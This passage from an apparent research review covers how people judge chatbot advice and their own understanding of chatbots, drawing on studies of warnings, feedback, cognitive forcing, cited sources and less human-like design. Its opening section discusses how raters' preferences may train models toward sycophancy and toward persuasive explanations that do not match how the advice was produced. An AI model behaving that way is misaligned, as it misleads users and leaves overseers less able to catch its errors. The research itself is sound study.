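A more accurate chatbot could still result in more errors going uncaught. Suppose a new version makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 drafts instead of 50, but writes so smoothly that Ines catches only 45% of them instead of 60%. Then 22 wrong answers would reach claimants, compared with 20 before. These numbers are invented, and a larger fall in errors or a smaller fall in her detection rate could reverse the result.

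There is evidence for separate steps of this argument. Stone and Stojnić note that non-expert raters often favour sycophantic replies, and Cheng and colleagues' participants did too. Longer explanations made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident but no more discerning, so a rater with no other information might reward length. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model for warmth can itself make it less accurate.

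These steps don't add up to proof, however. Cheng and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues tested ordinary participants, whereas paid raters may have instructions, time to look things up or expert knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues set out to make models warm, rather than getting warmth as a side effect of following raters' preferences. None of these studies followed raters' choices through training to measure their effect on how many errors overseers missed.

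Raters may also reward warmth less than the argument assumes. In *Personalized to Persuade*, praise and emojis made the assistant slightly less persuasive. If raters react to flattery in the same way, their choices would limit warmth.

Developers can reward correct answers directly in fields like mathematics, so raters' tastes probably matter most for questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether Tomas should take the job.

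They may matter even more for his follow-up question about why the chatbot advised against it. A rater who sees only the text of two explanations could judge which is kinder, clearer or more convincing, but couldn't tell which one matches the process that produced the advice, and so couldn't deliberately reward the faithful one.

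## What helps people judge their own understanding of a chatbot?

Suppose a friend wants to show Tomas how little he knows about how his chatbot reached its advice. She could try to make him less sure of himself, teach him to predict the chatbot better, or get him to check what it tells him. Any of these can happen without the others. Most researchers have measured whether people follow wrong advice, and only a few have measured whether people understand the system any better.

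### Asking people to explain the chatbot

Students in Elsayed and Verheyen's study rated their understanding of ChatGPT lower after trying to explain how it works, but they were no less willing to hand in its text as their own. If false confidence had made them willing, those whose ratings fell most should have lost the most interest in using it, but the researchers found no such link.

They suggest that many students may not have thought hard enough about the task for it to affect their decisions, or may not care how a chatbot works as long as it is useful. There was also little room for improvement, because the students' average willingness was only 2.90 out of 7 to begin with.

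Explaining is free and takes a few minutes, but it can't teach people much by itself. The students never read an expert's account of the mechanism, so even those who noticed a gap in their knowledge had nothing to fill it with.

### Warnings

The other students in the study read a message adapted from one Erasmus University Rotterdam had sent to its master's students. It warned that handing in AI text could be fraud, that the text might rest on unreliable or non-existent sources, and that detection software would probably catch it. Although the message didn't explain how ChatGPT works, the students then rated their understanding of ChatGPT significantly higher, and they were no less willing to use text from ChatGPT.

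Elsayed and Verheyen give two possible reasons for the higher ratings. Students may have felt that they should understand ChatGPT better after reading about it. Or they may have taken "understanding" to mean knowing what ChatGPT is for and what can go wrong, in which case the message had taught them something. The second reason seems quite likely, since many students in the other group had also confused understanding ChatGPT with knowing these things.

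Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a shorter warning shown with the advice. They gave 400 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. People answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. For another group, the researchers highlighted words to mark the model's uncertainty. A third group read an argument that supported an answer without stating it. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

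| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

The reminder looks best of the three changes. With it, people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, though neither difference was significant alone. Only the ratio between the two rates improved significantly (*p* = 0.04), and with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance. The reminder did not improve this ratio in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. None of the three changes made people's final answers significantly more accurate in either task.

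The reminder did affect confidence somewhat. On the law questions, people who saw it gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice. No other group showed this difference. The reminder also took them hardly any extra time. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes, and Tomas would have seen it hundreds of times by October.

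### Predicting the output and seeing the result

In the loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues, online participants became clearly less confident only when they saw how badly they had predicted the program. Feedback can also change how much people rely on an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance to how good the AI was, while those who didn't made no significant adjustment.

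Even with feedback, a consistently unhelpful AI persuaded people 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer. Its influence fell to a level that chance could explain (21%) only when people had been very confident beforehand and had learned from feedback that the AI was unhelpful. Feedback therefore seems to help people least when they are unsure, and uncertainty is often why they ask a chatbot.

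To test his beliefs about the chatbot, Tomas could write down what he expects it to advise if he doesn't mention his father, then ask it again that way. He should ask several times, because the answer can vary by chance. This would take perhaps 15 minutes.

Another approach is to tell people in advance where a model tends to fail. Researchers had tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, and people with its help did not answer exam questions any more accurately after the lesson. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They judge whether a type of question is worth teaching by two numbers:

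coverage = errors on this type of question ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors on this type of question ÷ correct answers on this type of question

Imagine a chatbot that makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Sixty of the questions are about blood thinners, and it gets 20 of them wrong. These questions account for 20 of the 100 errors, so their coverage is 20%. Their error ratio, wrong answers to right ones, is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. Someone whose father takes a blood thinner would benefit from knowing that the chatbot gets one in three of these questions wrong.

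In a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types of problem on which GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5. These accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, they found one such type, which accounted for 11.2%. There may therefore be less to teach people about the errors of better models, since these are rarer and more scattered. Automatic methods for finding error patterns also gave mixed results.

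Teaching people known patterns helped them anticipate when the model was likely to fail, but again did not make their answers more accurate. Someone may know that a chatbot is bad at a certain kind of equation and still be unable to solve one. Teaching these patterns is one of the few remedies that improved tested understanding, but the lesson could go out of date with the next model.

### Making people think before they see the advice

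Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about it before they can accept an answer. Doctors use similar methods, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of cognitive forcing with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI gave suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

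In the ordinary versions, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The forcing versions made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first and then revise it if they wished. When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary versions followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing versions, they followed the AI's choice 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time.

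People with no AI picked the right ingredient for the same meals 49% of the time, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. Forcing also made no difference to accuracy across all the meals, presumably because people rejected some good suggestions too.

Participants found the forcing versions more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), though not more difficult. Participants who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a design based on users' preferences might therefore choose one that left them more exposed to errors.

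Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking get the whole replacement right more than it helped people who don't, and only the first group improved significantly. Both groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient to remove.

Later experiments have tried similar methods with language models. In Bo and colleagues' study, people switched to wrong advice less often when the answer was implied rather than stated. But in the bean task, they also ignored more of the good advice and needed nearly twice as long, relative to the time they had spent on their own first answer.

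In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some first considered what would happen if a step changed, and some got no questions. The assumptions group accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the what-if group, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group with no questions. Because these results conflict, it is hard to recommend either kind of question. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the what-if group had accepted more faulty drafts than either of the others.

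In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model presented arguments for a different answer whenever a user's trust in it was high. Over-reliance among these users fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. This method targets the users who seem most likely to need it, but it requires an estimate of how much each user trusts the model at that moment.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge AI text better if they have started the work themselves. The 398 participants each wrote an essay about the four-day working week. Some had an ordinary chatbot throughout. Others started with a chatbot that acted as a tutor and would write text for them only after they had stated a position and given an argument for it. Everyone then looked, without help, for flaws in eight AI-written passages on the same subject.

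| | Ordinary chatbot | Had to write first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay copied from the chatbot | 47% | 27% |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 |
| Flaws both found and correctly identified | 38% | 44% (not significant) |

Writing first changed how people worked and took no extra time overall, but it did not make them significantly better at finding flaws. Another group got the full chatbot after a similar delay, whether or not they had written anything. They copied about as little (25%) and identified as many flaws (45%), so starting with a tutor may have mattered more than having to write before getting the full chatbot.

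None of these experiments tested whether people understood the AI better afterwards. Forcing can improve decisions by making people use what they know about meals or logic, without changing their understanding of the AI.

### Sources, contradictions and signs of doubt

Chatbots can also give people something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases. People ended up agreeing with it in nine of those, and their confidence averaged 6.15 out of 7.

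The researchers then encouraged participants to question ChatGPT further, for example by asking why its answer might be wrong. Participants kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only 8. Questioning a chatbot further can therefore make people more confident in an answer without improving the answer.

Some participants caught errors by opening sources. One question involved putting grains of rice on a Go board and doubling the number on each square. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer, but then checked the sources and noticed that it was based on the wrong board size.

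In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Theta was right on half of the questions, but participants weren't told this and got no feedback. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. The explanations gave facts supporting the answer, not an account of how Theta reached it.

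| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Minutes spent when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But even with sources alone, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so that rate would probably be lower for everyday questions.

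Sources also raised people's confidence when Theta was wrong. Some of this increase was justified, because it includes people who had found the error and rejected the answer. Others seem to have taken the links as a sign of quality without opening them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and only 45 clicked on one for all four answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who click may be more careful in general, so opening the sources may not explain the whole difference. Opening them also roughly doubled the time spent on a question.

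Contradictions in an explanation also helped people doubt wrong answers. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations did not. In one explanation, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight inconsistencies for users.

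Highlighting a model's uncertainty has worked less well. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, it made people less likely to switch to wrong advice, but they also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Their confidence rose more after bad decisions about whether to follow the advice than after good ones. The highlighting marked words to which the model had assigned low probability, which are not necessarily the words most likely to be false. Plain phrases may be easier to use, since Steyvers and colleagues' participants became less confident when a model wrote that it was unsure.

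These features help people judge a chatbot's answers rather than their own understanding of the chatbot. If Tomas asks about his father's painkiller, a link to the manufacturer's leaflet could show him that the answer is wrong, but not why the chatbot got it wrong or when it will be wrong again. He has no similar source to check for why it advised him to turn down the job.

### Teaching people about AI

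AI literacy courses usually cover what these systems are, what they can do and where they fail. No one seems to have published a trial of such a course that measured all three of rated understanding, tested understanding and checking. The nearest evidence comes from short lessons. Stringham and colleagues' lesson on failure patterns improved predictions, and Chen and colleagues' short videos made people more confident in their beliefs about language models.

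A short course might do harm if people with a little knowledge of AI are the most prone to automation bias, as they were in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. A teacher could guard against this by ending the course with a prediction test and showing students their scores.

*I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 blog post by 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre of four Dutch technical universities, raises a different objection. It argues that knowledge is necessary but does not protect people from harmful attachment, because the problem often lies in what they want rather than what they know. It retells the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who had seen ELIZA take shape over several months and was well aware that it was software. Even so, soon after she began typing to it, she wanted him out of the room.

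This seems right about attachment, and it fits the devoted users who told Manoli and colleagues that their chatbots were not sentient. The story about the secretary is less convincing, because she may have wanted privacy simply because Weizenbaum could read what she typed, a sensible concern whatever she thought of the program. A person can also respond warmly to a chatbot and still check a dose elsewhere. Literacy teaching might teach Tomas that his chatbot's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, even if he stays just as fond of it.

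### Less human-like design

Designers could also make chatbots seem less like people. In *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* (2026), Diefenbach and Ullrich argue that resembling human conversation makes chatbots convenient but creates an ethical problem. Bhat and Long object to simulated typing, recalled memories and an affirming tone because these make a system seem to understand when it does not. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests cutting back on typing indicators and word-by-word output, and adding an extra click or a disclaimer at critical points.

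These are proposals, but earlier experiments give them some support. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants were better at learning when to use an AI if it seemed less human, and Kirk and colleagues' colder chatbots gave people less of a false impression of memory. So a less human-like design might improve people's understanding as measured by tests, and most of the other remedies have not been shown to do that.

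Removing friendliness alone may not change reliance much. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied greetings that conveyed warmth or competence, among other features, and found that people relied 30% more on models they saw as more competent. A cold chatbot that sounds like an expert could still persuade people to accept its mistakes. Users would also lose something they enjoy, and some use chatbots mainly for company.

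### Reminders and long-standing users

None of these experiments recruited people for their long relationship with a chatbot, or tested a remedy on the chatbot they were close to. ChatGPT was still too new for Elsayed and Verheyen's students to have used it for long. About 19% of Bo and colleagues' participants used chatbots daily. More frequent users had a higher opinion of the advice but followed it no more or less appropriately than others. This is mildly encouraging, though people who use chatbots often are not necessarily attached to them.

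Users' attachment to a chatbot matters most when deciding whether to remind them that it is not a person. Someone who talks to a chatbot at night because nobody else is available already knows this, and a reminder may only make them feel more alone. They might stop using the chatbot without finding anyone else to talk to. How often this would happen is unknown, and other users might welcome the interruption. Companies should test such reminders with isolated users before introducing them, and measure distress as well as beliefs about the chatbot.

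A general reminder would also fail to correct Tomas's mistake. He thinks his chatbot weighed his Sundays against the salary and could report having done so, but he has never thought it was a person. He could learn from a note beside the advice which saved details the program had added to his message, and that its stated reasons may not match the process that produced the answer. He could then decide, for example, which detail to leave out when he asks again, without being told that the chatbot isn't a person.
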